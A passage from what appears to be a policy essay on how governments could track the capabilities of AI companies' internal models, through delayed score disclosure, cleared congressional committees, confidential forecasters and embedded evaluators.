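| 2 months | 135 hours | 11 September, three weeks before |
| 4 months | 190 hours | 11 July, 12 weeks before |
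| 6 months | 269 hours | 11 May, 20 weeks before |

With a lead of only two months, staff have already been using the first such model for up to three weeks when the rule begins. If the rule applies only when staff start using a model, it never covers this one. The officials could extend the rule to models already in use, but the testers would still arrive late. The officials calculated correctly from a wrong starting figure. Real officials would also lack a reliable way to measure horizons this long.

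Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work. But nobody outside a company can enforce a waiting period without knowing when the model finished training.

### Possible remedies

A congressional committee with security clearances could supervise a shared secret without making it public. Members would need technical staff they could freely consult, which Rockefeller did not have. Khan points out that the government lacks usable clearance and data-sharing arrangements for applying its classified expertise to AI evaluation, and thinks creating them may be harder than gathering the information. A committee cannot tell voters what it knows, so it repairs only part of the damage.

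Voters and planners would learn more if developers had to publish a few dated scores for each internal model 90 days after staff started using it. At the current pace, a score that old shows only about 60% of the present time horizon, but it would still have been enough to correct the rule in the example. With a two-month lead, officials on 1 January would have seen that the best internal model had a time horizon of 17 hours three months earlier. Although that is below the public model's 20 hours, projecting it forward a year gives 135 hours on 1 October, which would have shown officials that their threshold was too high. The disclosure requirement could also start soon. Khan considers transparency requirements the easiest part of a federal law to set up because templates already exist.

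Some results would be too sensitive to publish even after 90 days, especially in biology. For these, an agency could publish an unclassified summary saying, for example, that the best internal model solves twice as many tasks as the best public one, without naming the company. The officials writing the summary could slant it by choosing what to include and omit, as companies can in their own reports. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding in September, about Anthropic's reports, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Khan's suggestion for company reports would help here too. The author files a complete version with someone who can check it, and an adjudicator settles disputes over what to leave out. The cleared committee is the natural choice to check a summary by the executive branch.

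Independent forecasters with access to the confidential figures would help planners most. Statistical agencies already publish totals drawn from companies' confidential reports. A small team working for Congress could see developers' scores and the dates they were achieved, but publish only its forecasts. It would publish them as ranges on fixed dates, so that a sudden revision did not reveal which company had advanced. Anyone could later check the forecasts against released models, but not against models that were never released.

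The forecasters could get some of their data from embedded evaluators. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and he wants a law to require other developers to have them too. The law would also have to give the evaluators the right to share test scores with the forecasters.
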